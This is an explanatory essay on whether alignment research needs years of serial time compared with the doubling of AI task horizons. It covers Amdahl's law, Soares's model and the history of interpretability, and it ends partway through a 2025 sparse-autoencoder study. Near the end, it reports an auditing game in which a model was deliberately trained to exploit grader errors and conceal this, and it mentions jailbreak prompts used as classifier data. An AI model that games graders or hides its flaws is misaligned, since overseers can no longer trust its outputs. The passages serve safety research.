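# How long alignment research takes compared with how fast AI capabilities double

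## What does it mean for research to need serial time?

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Some of them argue that parts of this work need years of calendar time, which extra money and staff would not shorten. Meanwhile, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every few months. If both are true, AI systems may become dangerous before anyone has worked out how to control them. How worrying this is depends on why the research needs years, what exactly is doubling, and when a line of research counts as finished.

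Alignment is a research problem because models learn their behaviour from data. Developers choose the training procedure but do not write the behaviour line by line, and models sometimes learn behaviour that nobody wanted.

Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts this with only observing a model's outputs. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a hope that researchers could find the internal representations of concepts such as deception and intervene on them.

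Scalable oversight covers methods that let weaker supervisors judge the work of more capable systems. For example, a supervisor who cannot check a long proof might have two AI systems argue over its weakest step and then judge the argument. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes such a supervisor as able to offer only "weak supervision".

### Calendar time and labour

Researcher-years measure total labour, which is the number of researchers multiplied by the years they work. Ten people working for three years and thirty people working for one year both supply thirty researcher-years. Serial time is the calendar time needed to complete a chain of research steps in which each step depends on the one before.

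Dough that needs two hours to rise takes two hours whether one baker or ten are working. Ten bakers can make far more loaves by noon, but they can't finish the first loaf any sooner.

Training an AI model involves the same kind of waiting. The computer adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, in a long series of small corrections, and each correction starts from the result of the previous one. Anyone who wants to study the finished model has to wait for the run to end. Trammell (2026) says that such experiments have "serial depth" in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. More computing power lets a laboratory run more experiments side by side, but shortening any one of them takes a technical advance, such as faster chips.

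Suppose a team wants to know whether a new tool can detect deception inside a model. It trains a model with a known flaw, tries the tool, finds out why the tool failed and uses that to design the next model. Each round takes three months, so four rounds take a year. A bigger team could train several variants in each round and might guess some of the next round's questions in advance, but it would still have to wait for results before it could build on them. It also couldn't run every possible experiment at once and keep the best. Trammell calculates that for a model with ten trillion one-bit parameters, just storing every possible combination of parameter values would take a structure too large for light to cross in the age of the universe.

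Capability research also has to wait for results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model. These waits don't give alignment research more time, because the measured rate of AI progress already includes them. The comparison that matters is between the calendar time alignment research still needs and the calendar time it has left.

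### Amdahl's law

Computer designers faced this problem long before alignment researchers did. Amdahl (1967) argued against the idea that many linked processors would outperform a single fast one. About 40 per cent of the instructions in production runs went on managing data, and that work appeared to be sequential. He estimated that even if engineers cut it by half or more, it would limit the whole machine to five to seven times the speed of sequential processing.

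His article contained no equations. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, gives the formula that people now call Amdahl's law, which for a research project reads:

speed-up = 1/(s + (1 - s)/n)

Here s is the serial share, the fraction of a project's work that people cannot do in parallel, and n is the number of workers as a multiple of the present staff. As n grows, (1 - s)/n shrinks towards zero while s stays the same, so the speed-up can never exceed 1/s.

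If a programme would take its present staff ten years and has a serial share of 0.2, two of those years are serial work and the other eight are work that more people could share. Ten times the staff would finish the shareable work in 0.8 years but would still need two years for the serial work, so the programme would take 2.8 years. Hiring even more people could not bring the total below two years. The table gives the years to completion for this programme and two others that differ only in their serial share.

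| Staff, as a multiple of the present staff | s = 0.05 | s = 0.2 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 5.25 | 6 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 1.45 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 2.08 | 5.05 |
| No limit | 0.5 | 2 | 5 |

Finishing sooner also takes more labour. Ten times the staff working for 2.8 years uses as much labour as the original team would in 28 years, but the original team would have finished the programme in ten. During the two serial years, nine-tenths of the enlarged staff can do nothing to finish the programme sooner.

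Amdahl's law was about processors, but there is some evidence that it also applies to workers that reason. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compared how long a single AI agent took on tasks with how long a team took when the experimenters had divided the work among its members beforehand. The law set a clear bound on the gains. Teams helped most on tasks that split cleanly, and hardly at all on highly serial ones. Research is harder to divide than these tasks, because nobody can assign the parts of a problem before understanding them.

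The formula assumes that the divisible work can be split perfectly, with no time lost to meetings, duplicated effort or training new people, so 2.8 years is a best case. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies Amdahl's law to people working with AI agents, also cites Brooks's law, a rule from software engineering that adding people to a late project increases the communication burden quadratically.

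Amdahl's formula may be too pessimistic in another respect. Gustafson and his colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories ran three physics programs on a machine with 1,024 processors and obtained speed-ups of between 1,016 and 1,021. The serial shares were 0.4 to 0.8 per cent, for which the formula allows speed-ups of only about 110 to 200. The difference arises because people with a bigger machine usually run a bigger problem, and it is mostly the divisible part that grows. A larger alignment field would likewise answer more questions each year, but this would help much more if safety comes from answering many separate questions than if it depends on finishing one long chain of them.

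A project's serial share depends on the tools its staff have, so it can change over time. Trammell describes a robot factory whose engineers have to identify, build and test improvements over several rounds. With today's tools, adding engineers can't eliminate the rounds, but an accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. The 0.2 in the worked case is invented, and Trammell says researchers have barely studied how well AI research in general can be divided into parallel work.

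### What doubles

The comparison measures AI capabilities by the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI model completes half the time. METR, an organisation that tests the most capable AI systems, explains the method on its tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR uses a suite of over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it pays skilled professionals to do the work and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task, usually six times.

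Agents tend to do worse on tasks that take people longer, so the testers fit a falling curve to the results. In a March post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) describes each model's curve with two numbers: the horizon, which is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50 per cent, and a slope, which sets how fast success changes with length.

The 50 per cent success rate is an average over rather different tasks. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. METR found that it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

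METR (2026), in a January note on the measure's limitations, explains that the horizon is the amount of serial human labour an AI system can replace. People often mistake it for the length of time the system can work by itself, but the system may finish much sooner. The labour is serial because METR counts only coherent pieces of work that nobody could trivially split up. A thousand one-hour maths problems therefore count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. A rising horizon thus means that AI systems can complete longer chains of dependent steps, which is also the kind of work that is supposed to hold alignment research back.

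The doubling time is how much calendar time the 50% time horizon takes to double. If it is constant, going from one hour to two takes as long as going from 1,000 hours to 2,000. Starting from one hour, three doublings give eight hours, a working day, and eleven give about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. If each doubling took six months, a figure chosen only for easy arithmetic, eleven doublings would take five and a half years.

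This puts both sides of the comparison in the same unit. In the worked case, hiring more people could not remove two years of the work. If the horizon doubles every six months, it doubles four times in those two years, going from one hour to 16 hours. The full 2.8 years allow between five and six doublings, a nearly fiftyfold increase.

A model's time horizon is weaker evidence about its performance in real jobs than it seems. The tasks are self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check, and the human times resemble those of a new hire or freelance contractor more than those of someone who knows the project. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks. The measure doesn't show how long a horizon would make a model dangerous, so setting a deadline based on doublings requires a further argument.

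### When is a method mature?

The time a method takes to mature is also hard to measure, because it depends on where the count starts and stops. In medicine, for example, researchers often repeat that evidence takes 17 years to reach clinical practice. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on such delays and found that three separate estimates of 17 years were based on different points in the process. One study in their review found a median of eight years from publication to a clinical guideline, while another found an average of 28 years from the enabling science to a drug on the market.

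AI has no settled scale either. Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, found that the existing frameworks for rating the readiness of AI technologies resist direct comparison, and merged three of them into a scale of nine levels. For alignment methods a coarser yardstick of five stages is enough:

1. Idea stated: a publication proposes the method for use on AI systems.
2. First demonstration: the method works in an experiment, perhaps only on a small model or an artificial task.
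3. Working on a frontier model: researchers get it to work on one of the most capable models of the day.
4. Used in a release decision: a developer takes the results into account when deciding whether to release a model.
5. Shown reliable: tests in which the testers know the right answer establish how often the method fails, including on models that conceal what the testers are looking for.

Use and reliability need separate stages because people adopt methods that nobody has shown to work. Morris and colleagues cite lidocaine, which doctors widely gave heart-attack patients as a preventive treatment for 25 years without evidence that it worked. The same could happen with interpretability. Researchers use many of its tools to study a simpler stand-in for the model, and Barez and colleagues point out that finding no mechanism for deception in the stand-in does not show that the model itself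 has none. A developer who released a model on the basis of such a search would have reached the fourth stage, use, but not the fifth, reliability.

Estimates of how long a line of research took can differ by decades depending on the start and end dates chosen. One of interpretability's main tools is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that translates a model's activations (its internal signals) into more readable features, only a few of which are active at once. Barez and colleagues trace its mathematics to work on sparse coding from 1996, and the modern research programme on neural-network "circuits" to 2020. By mid-2024, 28 years after the first date and four after the second, researchers were using sparse autoencoders on models with billions of parameters. If the end date is when someone shows that understanding models makes them safer, it has not arrived, since Barez and colleagues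 describe that assumption as largely untested. Scalable oversight has no end date yet either. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) see progress in limited scenarios but no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

Even with agreed stages, a field's long history does not prove that its work needed a long serial time. Morris and colleagues note that delays in medical research include both the work itself and waits that add no value. A field may also have moved slowly because hardly anyone worked in it, in which case more staff would have helped. In the first row of the table, the programme takes ten years with its original staff at every serial share, so the serial share cannot be worked out from the duration alone. The dates of past stages can therefore give an upper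 limit on the serial time those steps needed with the tools of their day. To find out how much of that time was unavoidable, one has to look at why each step waited for the one before.

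## Why might alignment research contain steps that more people cannot shorten?

In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, answered this question with a deliberately simple model. In his model, aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches people across most intellectual work, takes 1,000 researcher-years. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. Soares thought it more realistic to imagine 1,800 people working for ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time, which also gives 900 researcher-years of correct work. The other 100 researcher-years consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people work on them.

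Four people could work on the four long pieces at once, so the whole programme needs 25 years. In that time, 36 other researchers could each complete five short pieces, one after another. Forty researchers are therefore enough, and adding more would save no time.

If AGI is 26 years away, the forty finish with a year to spare. If somebody's research brings AGI forward by two years, the long pieces are still a year from completion when it arrives. Soares calls this a death sentence, even if the same research also completes all 900 researcher-years of divisible work. He was arguing against people who justify speeding up AI by saying that their work helps alignment more than it helps capabilities.

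This result comes from assuming 25-year pieces. If the same 100 researcher-years came in ten pieces of ten years, a hundred people could finish the whole programme in ten years. Moving AGI from 26 years away to 24 would then leave 14 years to spare, and giving up two years for 900 researcher-years of finished work might be worthwhile. Each 25-year piece is only 2.5 per cent of the total labour, so the total is a poor guide to whether the programme can meet a deadline.

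The sudden switch from safety to disaster also depends on knowing exactly how long the pieces take. If the longest piece were equally likely to take anything from 5 to 45 years, losing two years would lower the chance of finishing in time from 52.5 to 47.5 per cent. That is still a large loss, but it could be weighed against a benefit. Soares said his real view was more complex than the model. His reasons for expecting long pieces come from the history of science.

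### New concepts and new generations

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded Soares's institute, made a similar argument nine years earlier in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013). He expected research on safe ("friendly") AI to be more mathematical and to depend more on insight than other AI research. He thought developers could more easily cobble together an unsafe system from many pieces, so their work would divide better among many people.

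Soares adds that some advances require a researcher to rethink the basic concepts of a subject, which he thinks is hard to do without withdrawing for several years. His examples are Einstein's general theory of relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry. A hundred physicists could hardly have divided Einstein's work among themselves in advance, because nobody knew what the parts were.

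Soares also thinks that fields often grow up around slightly wrong ideas. A new generation learns those ideas, and enough technique to understand the problem, while still young enough to try a completely different approach. He sees this pattern in mathematical analysis, quantum physics and metamathematics (the mathematical study of mathematics). If alignment needs three such rounds, he argues, no field could get through them in five years, however large and important it had become, and even 25 years seems fast to him.

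These two reasons support rather different lengths of time. Einstein worked on general relativity from about 1907 to 1915, so a piece of that kind would take well under 24 years. Quantum theory took about 25 years to go from Max Planck's first paper on it in 1900 to the new mechanics that Werner Heisenberg introduced in 1925, when he was 23. The need for a new generation is the main reason a single piece could last as long as Soares assumes.

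The evidence for that need is thin. Soares quotes Planck's remark that new scientific truths win because their opponents die and a younger generation grows up with them. *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?* tests this idea on fiction instead of science, partly because scientists now work in such large teams that the contributions of different age groups are hard to separate. Soares's cases are famous successes, and he doesn't count the fields that changed their concepts quickly.

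Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, uses different examples. In August 2019 he said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* that many technical problems look intractable and then are solved after ten years of effort. If you generated algorithmic problems at random, he suggested, many would be impossible, but many of the possible ones would take a year and many of the rest ten or a hundred. He thought that very few cleanly stated problems were solvable but extremely hard. Messier problems were more likely to need a lot of work, and alignment is a messy problem, so his examples may not transfer well either. If the pieces of alignment research do take ten years, Soares's conclusion is reversed.

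Soares thinks alignment research varies in how serial it is, meaning how hard it is to split among people working at the same time. Observing how AI systems behave is easy to split, because many people can make different observations at once. He imagines a large number of researchers studying the first artificial mind, provided that they have tools good enough to see what it is thinking. Work that needs a theory of minds or of optimisation is much harder to split, and he puts much current research somewhere in between.

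*Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* makes nearly the same distinction between parallel and serial problems. Its parallel examples include model psychology (the study of how models behave) and AI control (preventing harm from models that may be untrustworthy). Researchers can start new projects in these areas without waiting for results from the others. The serial examples include ontology identification, the problem of matching the concepts inside an AI system to human ones. Later work has to wait until a central problem of this kind is solved.

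### Do alignment researchers add up?

In 2023 Soares added that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack", meaning that doubling a team of good researchers wouldn't bring a solution much closer. He thought that researchers mostly had their own ideas about how to solve the problem, so a new researcher would start a separate attempt and do little to speed up existing attempts.

Separate attempts are still worth having. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of succeeding, 100 attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one success. More attempts could also produce a success sooner. If every attempt eventually worked but was equally likely to take any time from 10 to 30 years, a single attempt would take 20 years on average, the fastest of nine would take about 12, and the fastest of 99 would take just over ten. More people would therefore shorten the wait considerably,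 but not below the ten-year minimum.

This reply is weaker if the attempts resemble one another. A hundred teams that had all learned the same mistaken framework might all fail for the same reason, and Soares's account of how fields develop gives reason to expect this. Trammell makes a related point about AI researchers, whose copies have similar biases. He compares them to a hundred Einsteins, who might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. Funders who want the benefit of many attempts would have to pay for approaches they think are wrong.

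Researchers' efforts may also have failed to stack because the field has been so small. In an online discussion of Soares's argument, a researcher with experience of academia guessed that only one pair of competent researchers in 200 to 1,000 would share an approach to a new problem and get on well enough to make each other more productive. Ten people make 45 pairs, so even at one in 200, the chance of at least one good match is about one in five. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* cites an estimate of 300 full-time technical AI safety researchers, who make 44,850 pairs, of which between about 45 and 224 would match. This relies on one person's guess and treats the pairs as independent, but it shows how efforts could fail to stack in a field of ten people and begin to stack in a field of several hundred.

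### Five sources of delay

Soares's model includes a minimum time for a piece of research but not the reasons for it. There are at least five possible reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

**Missing concepts** cause the delay that Soares has in mind, and extra staff help mainly by making more independent attempts. They could also free up time for the people already thinking about the problem. Participants in a discussion of how to divide serial work suggested giving researchers assistants, experts who can answer questions on demand, and even someone to mow the lawn. *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, a reply to Yudkowsky, applies the same idea to the whole economy. If better technology lets each person do more in a lifetime, one researcher can complete a sequence of work that would otherwise take several, each starting from ignorance.

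Hiring without such care might even make new concepts harder to establish. *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, an immunologist's personal account, describes Chu and Evans's study of 90 million papers. They found that as research in a field intensifies, new papers get noticed less easily and the accepted view becomes harder to challenge.

Researchers may be unable to study some questions until more capable models exist. In a discussion of Soares's model, one participant pointed out that people can't make sense of the visual filters learned by a shallow network trained on handwritten digits, but can mostly understand those of a deep network trained on a large collection of photographs. A researcher who had only the shallow network might have concluded that interpretability was hopeless. Christiano likewise expected researchers to learn from more powerful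 systems whether AI models become deceptive despite modest efforts to prevent it.

Building those systems sooner would shorten this delay, but it would also bring the danger sooner, and Soares doubts that much time will remain once they exist. Two safer options are for researchers to study a flaw they have deliberately trained into a present-day model, or for developers to let outside researchers examine new models before release. Neither option can reveal everything about a model more capable than any built so far.

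**The running time of experiments.** Faster chips, smaller models, and stopping each experiment as soon as the answer is clear would all shorten the wait between dependent experiments. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* distinguishes the number of dependencies in a research area from the length of its individual tasks. For example, many teams can build training environments at once, but each environment still takes a long time to build. A field like that can employ many people and still take a long time to produce its first result.

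Training more researchers at once doesn't make any of them experienced sooner. The delay matters less if training starts before the researchers are needed. Recruiting from neighbouring fields can shorten it, as can mentors who steer newcomers away from predictable mistakes. None of this solves Soares's generational problem, in which students have to learn a flawed framework before they can replace it. AIs that do research might avoid the ordinary part of the delay because, as Trammell notes, new copies can start with the same knowledge as the old ones.

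Checking results may be one such step, because a bigger workforce can produce claims faster than anyone can check them. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* gives the example of interpretability. When many new researchers entered the field, they could report interesting results after explaining perhaps 40 to 60 per cent of a behaviour, although the important details may lie in the last 1 per cent. The work looked more useful than it was, though it wasn't wrong, and the field changed course partly because other researchers objected.

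Some kinds of alignment research take longer to check than others. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith says that much empirical alignment research resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He is less confident about conceptual research, where evaluation often comes down to "humans think about it". *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, warns that many alignment tasks have no clear criteria for success and that human judgement on them is systematically flawed. It concludes that research produced by AI agents would contain undetected errors even if the agents weren't trying to deceive anyone.

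Clear tests make alignment research easier to check, but even the easily checked part may depend on conceptual work. Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception, and scored the results on safety benchmarks. A benchmark can be used to score a thousand attempts almost as easily as ten, but someone still has to decide whether it measures the right thing. A reader replying to Carlsmith's essay described looking up how long neurotransmitters take to be reabsorbed and finding very different numbers. More measurements would not have explained the differences until somebody worked out what each one was measuring.

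The five delays can overlap, so adding them together would overstate the total wait. Students can learn while experiments run, and theorists can work while engineers build the next model. Shortening one delay finishes the research sooner only if that delay is holding up the rest of the work. For example, faster chips would not help a field that had run out of good ideas for experiments.

### Engineering, craft and the missing measurement

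One critic of Soares pointed out that all his historical examples come from mathematics and theory, where work is unusually serial. Engineering is much easier to divide among people, as the rapid technical progress of wartime suggests. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* similarly describes aligning superhuman systems as a solvable machine-learning problem that researchers can study scientifically as models advance, if they put in enough effort.

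A defender of Soares replied that alignment has not yet reached the engineering stage, because engineers need a specification and nobody knew, even in principle, what solving the problem would involve. Once somebody did, many people could work on the details at once. Soares's model allows for this, since nine-tenths of the work in it can be divided among people. Both sides would therefore expect rapid progress on benchmarks, so such progress is poor evidence against Soares unless it also makes the missing theory unnecessary.

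The theory may be unnecessary. Engineers have built many things that worked before anyone could fully explain them, and another critic suggested that practical alignment methods might be good enough for systems of limited ability. Those systems could then help improve the methods before developers built more capable ones. If alignment stayed ahead of capabilities at every step, nobody would need a complete theory at the start. The critic accepted that this would work only if AI improved gradually, and that developers would probably have to agree not to build systems they couldn't align.

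Soares's side denies asking for perfection. In the same discussion, a defender quoted Yudkowsky as saying he would accept a powerful AI system with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought existing methods would not meet even that standard. So the two sides disagree more about what craft alone can achieve than about how safe a system must be. Christiano thought several partial successes might together be enough: the problem might be easier than feared, researchers might understand some of it in advance, and people might decline to build a system that they expected to destroy everything they valued.

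A more practical difficulty is that someone has to recognise serial work before giving it priority. One participant in the discussion of Soares's model argued that people often learn which problems matter from research that can easily be divided among many people. Funders who cut that research to concentrate on theory might support 25 years of work on the wrong theory. Long serial tasks could still exist, but choosing between the two kinds of work is harder than in the model, which treats the serial work as already identified.

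Nobody has measured how much of alignment research has to be done in sequence. In 2020 someone posted the question *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research?* online and asked for an article explaining the idea. People replied with Yudkowsky's post and an interview in which Christiano appeared to reject the claim. The two had disagreed about it in 2013, when each gave odds based on his own judgement. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Christiano put the probability of the whole chain of claims behind it, including those about economic growth, below 1 per cent. Yudkowsky replied with odds of between two and four to one that safe AI involved problems of insight that were relatively hard to divide among researchers.

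Other comments on the 2013 post suggest why the serial share might matter less than Yudkowsky feared. One commenter noted that institutions such as peer review already help people divide work that is naturally serial. Another compared safety research with the semiconductor industry, which had so much money that it had probably used up most of the gains from working in parallel. Safety research had very little money, so a lack of staff may have held it back long before any serial limit did. The field has more money now, and this argument weakens as the field grows.

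Trammell proposes an experiment to measure the limit for AI agents. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and compare their progress over a fixed period. Fixing the period would help separate the losses from working in parallel from the tendency of problems to get harder as a field advances. The experiment would also show how many agents could work together before they began to duplicate one another's work, and whether better coordination tools raised that number. But it requires a problem on which progress can be scored, and nobody yet knows how to score the work that Soares expects to take 25 years.

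## How long did interpretability take to become usable?

Interpretability took about five and a half years to go from a published research programme to use in release assessments, and nobody has yet shown that it is reliable. Progress was very uneven. Researchers took three and a half years to get past an obstacle they could have studied on a laptop, but only seven months to move the solution from a toy language model to a commercial one.

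### Reading single neurons

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron has an activation, a number that changes with the input. Feature visualisation is the oldest way to find out what a neuron in an image model responds to. A researcher starts with random noise, works out how to change each pixel to raise the neuron's activation, changes the pixels slightly and repeats this many times. If the resulting image is full of wheels, the neuron probably detects wheels. Researchers at the University of Montreal described a version of the method in 2009.

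These pictures suggest what a neuron detects but not how it does so. Chris Olah began trying to work that out from the network's weights in 2018. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues published the resulting research programme in *Zoom In* in March 2020. They studied InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014 with a few million weights. They claimed that networks contain understandable features and that the weights connect these features into "circuits" that people can read as algorithms.

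The researchers' best evidence concerned neurons that detect curves. They generated images that activated these neurons strongly, checked which photographs did the same, and tested the neurons on artificial curves drawn at different angles. They then worked out the curve-detecting algorithm from the weights and wrote their own version by hand, which behaved much like the original. They also found a car detector that combined windows at the top of an image with wheels at the bottom.

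This probably came so late mainly because too few people were working on it. Olah and colleagues describe only a few researchers taking up the work from one another, and a single neuron could take a long time to study. A missing model or a shortage of computing power doesn't explain the delay, since InceptionV1 was almost six years old and feature visualisation was older still. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei recalls that most people thought networks were inscrutable and that Olah was unusual in trying to understand everything inside one. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which he and Olah left OpenAI to help found.

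At Anthropic they turned to language models. In December 2021, 21 months after *Zoom In*, the company's researchers published a mathematical framework for transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. To simplify the problem, they studied models with at most two layers and no ordinary neurons. These models used only attention, which moves information between words. Some parts of the models continued patterns from earlier in a text. If "Mrs Dalloway" had already appeared, they made "Dalloway" more likely after the next "Mrs".

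Amodei says the team found such mechanisms immediately once it had the mathematics and software. Language models had been available for several years, so the delay came from missing ideas and from the time a small group needed to start again in a new company.

### Why single neurons were not enough

Olah and colleagues had already found the next obstacle in 2020: some neurons respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the connection between them could represent 25 different relationships. They also found that the signal from a neuron that detected only cars spread in the next layer across neurons that mostly detected dogs.

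Superposition means that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons, so single neurons mix several concepts. A network with four neurons can store four concepts if each concept gets its own neuron, but six if each gets a different pair. Neurons 1 and 2 might together stand for dogs, 1 and 3 for tax law, and 1 and 4 for Tuesdays. Someone studying neuron 1 alone would learn very little, because it responds to all three.

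The scheme fails when too many concepts occur together. If all four neurons are active, the cause could be the concept for neurons 1 and 2 plus the one for 3 and 4, or the concept for 1 and 3 plus the one for 2 and 4. Superposition therefore works best for concepts that rarely occur together.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect deliberately by training tiny networks to pass invented features through a layer with too few neurons to give each feature its own. In one example, five features passed through two neurons. The network kept only the most important features when they were present most of the time, but when each was rare it stored all five, with some interference between them.

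This paper appeared 30 months after *Zoom In*, although its experiments needed only a small model and little computing power. Olah and colleagues had already named the idea, but researchers lacked a reason to give it priority. According to Amodei, they realised how central the problem was only after they moved to language models, where the vast majority of neurons seemed to be incoherent mixtures.

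A later attempt to interpret neurons automatically supported that impression. OpenAI used GPT-4, its best model in 2023, to write short explanations of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that the explanations accounted for more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7 per cent.

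### How a sparse autoencoder works

If concepts correspond to combinations of neurons, researchers need a way to find those combinations. A sparse autoencoder learns them from examples, without researchers having to specify the concepts in advance.

1. Researchers run a language model on a large amount of text and record the activations at one point in the network. Each record is a list of numbers, x.
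2. An encoder turns x into a much longer list of feature strengths, f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ). ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so many features can be switched off completely.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild the original activations from the features, x̂ = W_d f + b_d. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, that is, the combination of neurons that stands for it.
4. Training adjusts the weights and biases (the W and b terms) to make a loss as small as possible across all the recorded activations.
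5. Researchers, or another AI model, read the passages on which each feature is strongest and give it a label. They can then raise or lower the feature inside the language model to check that its behaviour changes as the label predicts.

The usual loss is:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term measures how badly the features reproduce the activations. The second is the sum of all the feature strengths, multiplied by λ, which the researchers choose. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse. The directions in W_d are fixed at length one because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long.

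In the four-neuron example, dogs produce the activations (1, 1, 0, 0). The autoencoder could describe them exactly with two features, one for each active neuron, at a strength of 1 each. It could also describe them exactly with a single "dog" feature that points along both neurons, at a strength of √2, or about 1.41. The penalty is 2λ for two features and about 1.41λ for one, so training favours the dog feature.

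The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate how strongly a concept is present. With λ at 0.2, the loss is smallest when the dog feature has a strength of about 1.31 instead of 1.41. Some later versions penalise the number of active features instead of their strengths, but this limits only the average number. A few features can still be active on a large share of all text, often for no reason anyone can identify, if the others are active less often.

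Neither loss measures meaning. Researchers hope that the shortest description of a model's activations will also be understandable, but they have no list of the model's true concepts to check it against.

### Was the long wait for sparse coding necessary?

The mathematics of sparse coding was published in 1996, but it took 27 years to produce a convincing result on a language model. Most of that wait was unavoidable, because there were no capable language models to study. The wait after March 2020 looks more like a missed opportunity, because by then the mathematics, the idea of superposition and suitable language models all existed. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues hoped to "unfold" a network so that each neuron had one meaning, which is close to what a sparse autoencoder is meant to do. They thanked Bruno Olshausen, one of the two neuroscientists behind the 1996 work, for his comments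 on the paper.

Amodei credits Arora and colleagues with describing the basic idea of superposition in 2016, and by 2021 another group had applied a related method to language model activations. The demonstration that persuaded the field came in October 2023, 43 months after *Zoom In*. It used a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, which was tiny even by 2020 standards.

The right tool was less obvious in 2020 than it is in hindsight. Researchers could also have tried to train networks without mixed neurons, and signal processing offers many other techniques. Amodei says the theoretical work convinced his team that superposition was the right hypothesis to pursue. Other researchers arrived at sparse autoencoders at about the same time, 12 to 13 months after *Toy Models of Superposition*, which fits the view that the theory had to come first.

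Even so, someone only had to connect two known ideas, and a larger field would probably have done it sooner, so the 43 months are weak evidence for a long serial time. They do support Soares's weaker claim that hiring more people to continue the existing approach, in this case reading neurons one by one, might have done little to remove the obstacle.

### From 512 neurons to a commercial model

In the October 2023 demonstration, Anthropic's researchers broke the 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. One neuron had responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Many of the features responded to a single kind of text, such as DNA sequences or legal language.

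Seven months later, in May 2024, the company applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and found over 30 million features. Researchers could also change the model's behaviour by adjusting these features. When they amplified one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million would be at most 3 per cent.

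Applying the method to large models was mainly a problem of engineering and computing power, and extra resources helped. It also depended on better AI. No team could label millions of features by hand, so Anthropic had an AI model do it. If someone had invented the method in 2020, they could have tested it on small models straight away but might still have had to wait for a model good enough to label the features of a large one.

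Features show which concepts are present but not how the model uses them. In March 2025, ten months later, Anthropic published a method for tracing circuits between features and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller commercial models. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated a feature for Texas and then one for Austin. Circuit tracing also showed that the model chose rhymes before it wrote the lines that led up to them. The researchers said they got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

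The same month, Anthropic tested whether interpretability could help find a deliberately hidden fault. One team trained a model to exploit errors in the automated grader that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Four other teams, who did not know what was wrong with the model, had three days to find out. Three succeeded, and the one that failed could only converse with the model, without access to its internals or training data.

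Amodei says some of the successful teams made productive use of interpretability. Those teams also had the training data, so the game does not show how much interpretability contributed. A trial with four teams and one planted fault could not establish how often such an investigation would succeed, let alone how often it would raise a false alarm.

### The 2025 setback

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on practical tasks. Researchers had spent a year and a half improving sparse autoencoders but had rarely made such comparisons. The team reasoned that if the method would eventually be useful for ambitious purposes, it should already make something new possible.

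The team tried to detect whether a user was asking a model for something harmful. They used Gemma 2, an open model with nine billion parameters. The training set had 4,046 prompts, some containing jailbreaks, which are wordings that get round a model's safeguards. Another 3,850 prompts came from different sources and contained jailbreaks absent from the training set. The team also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

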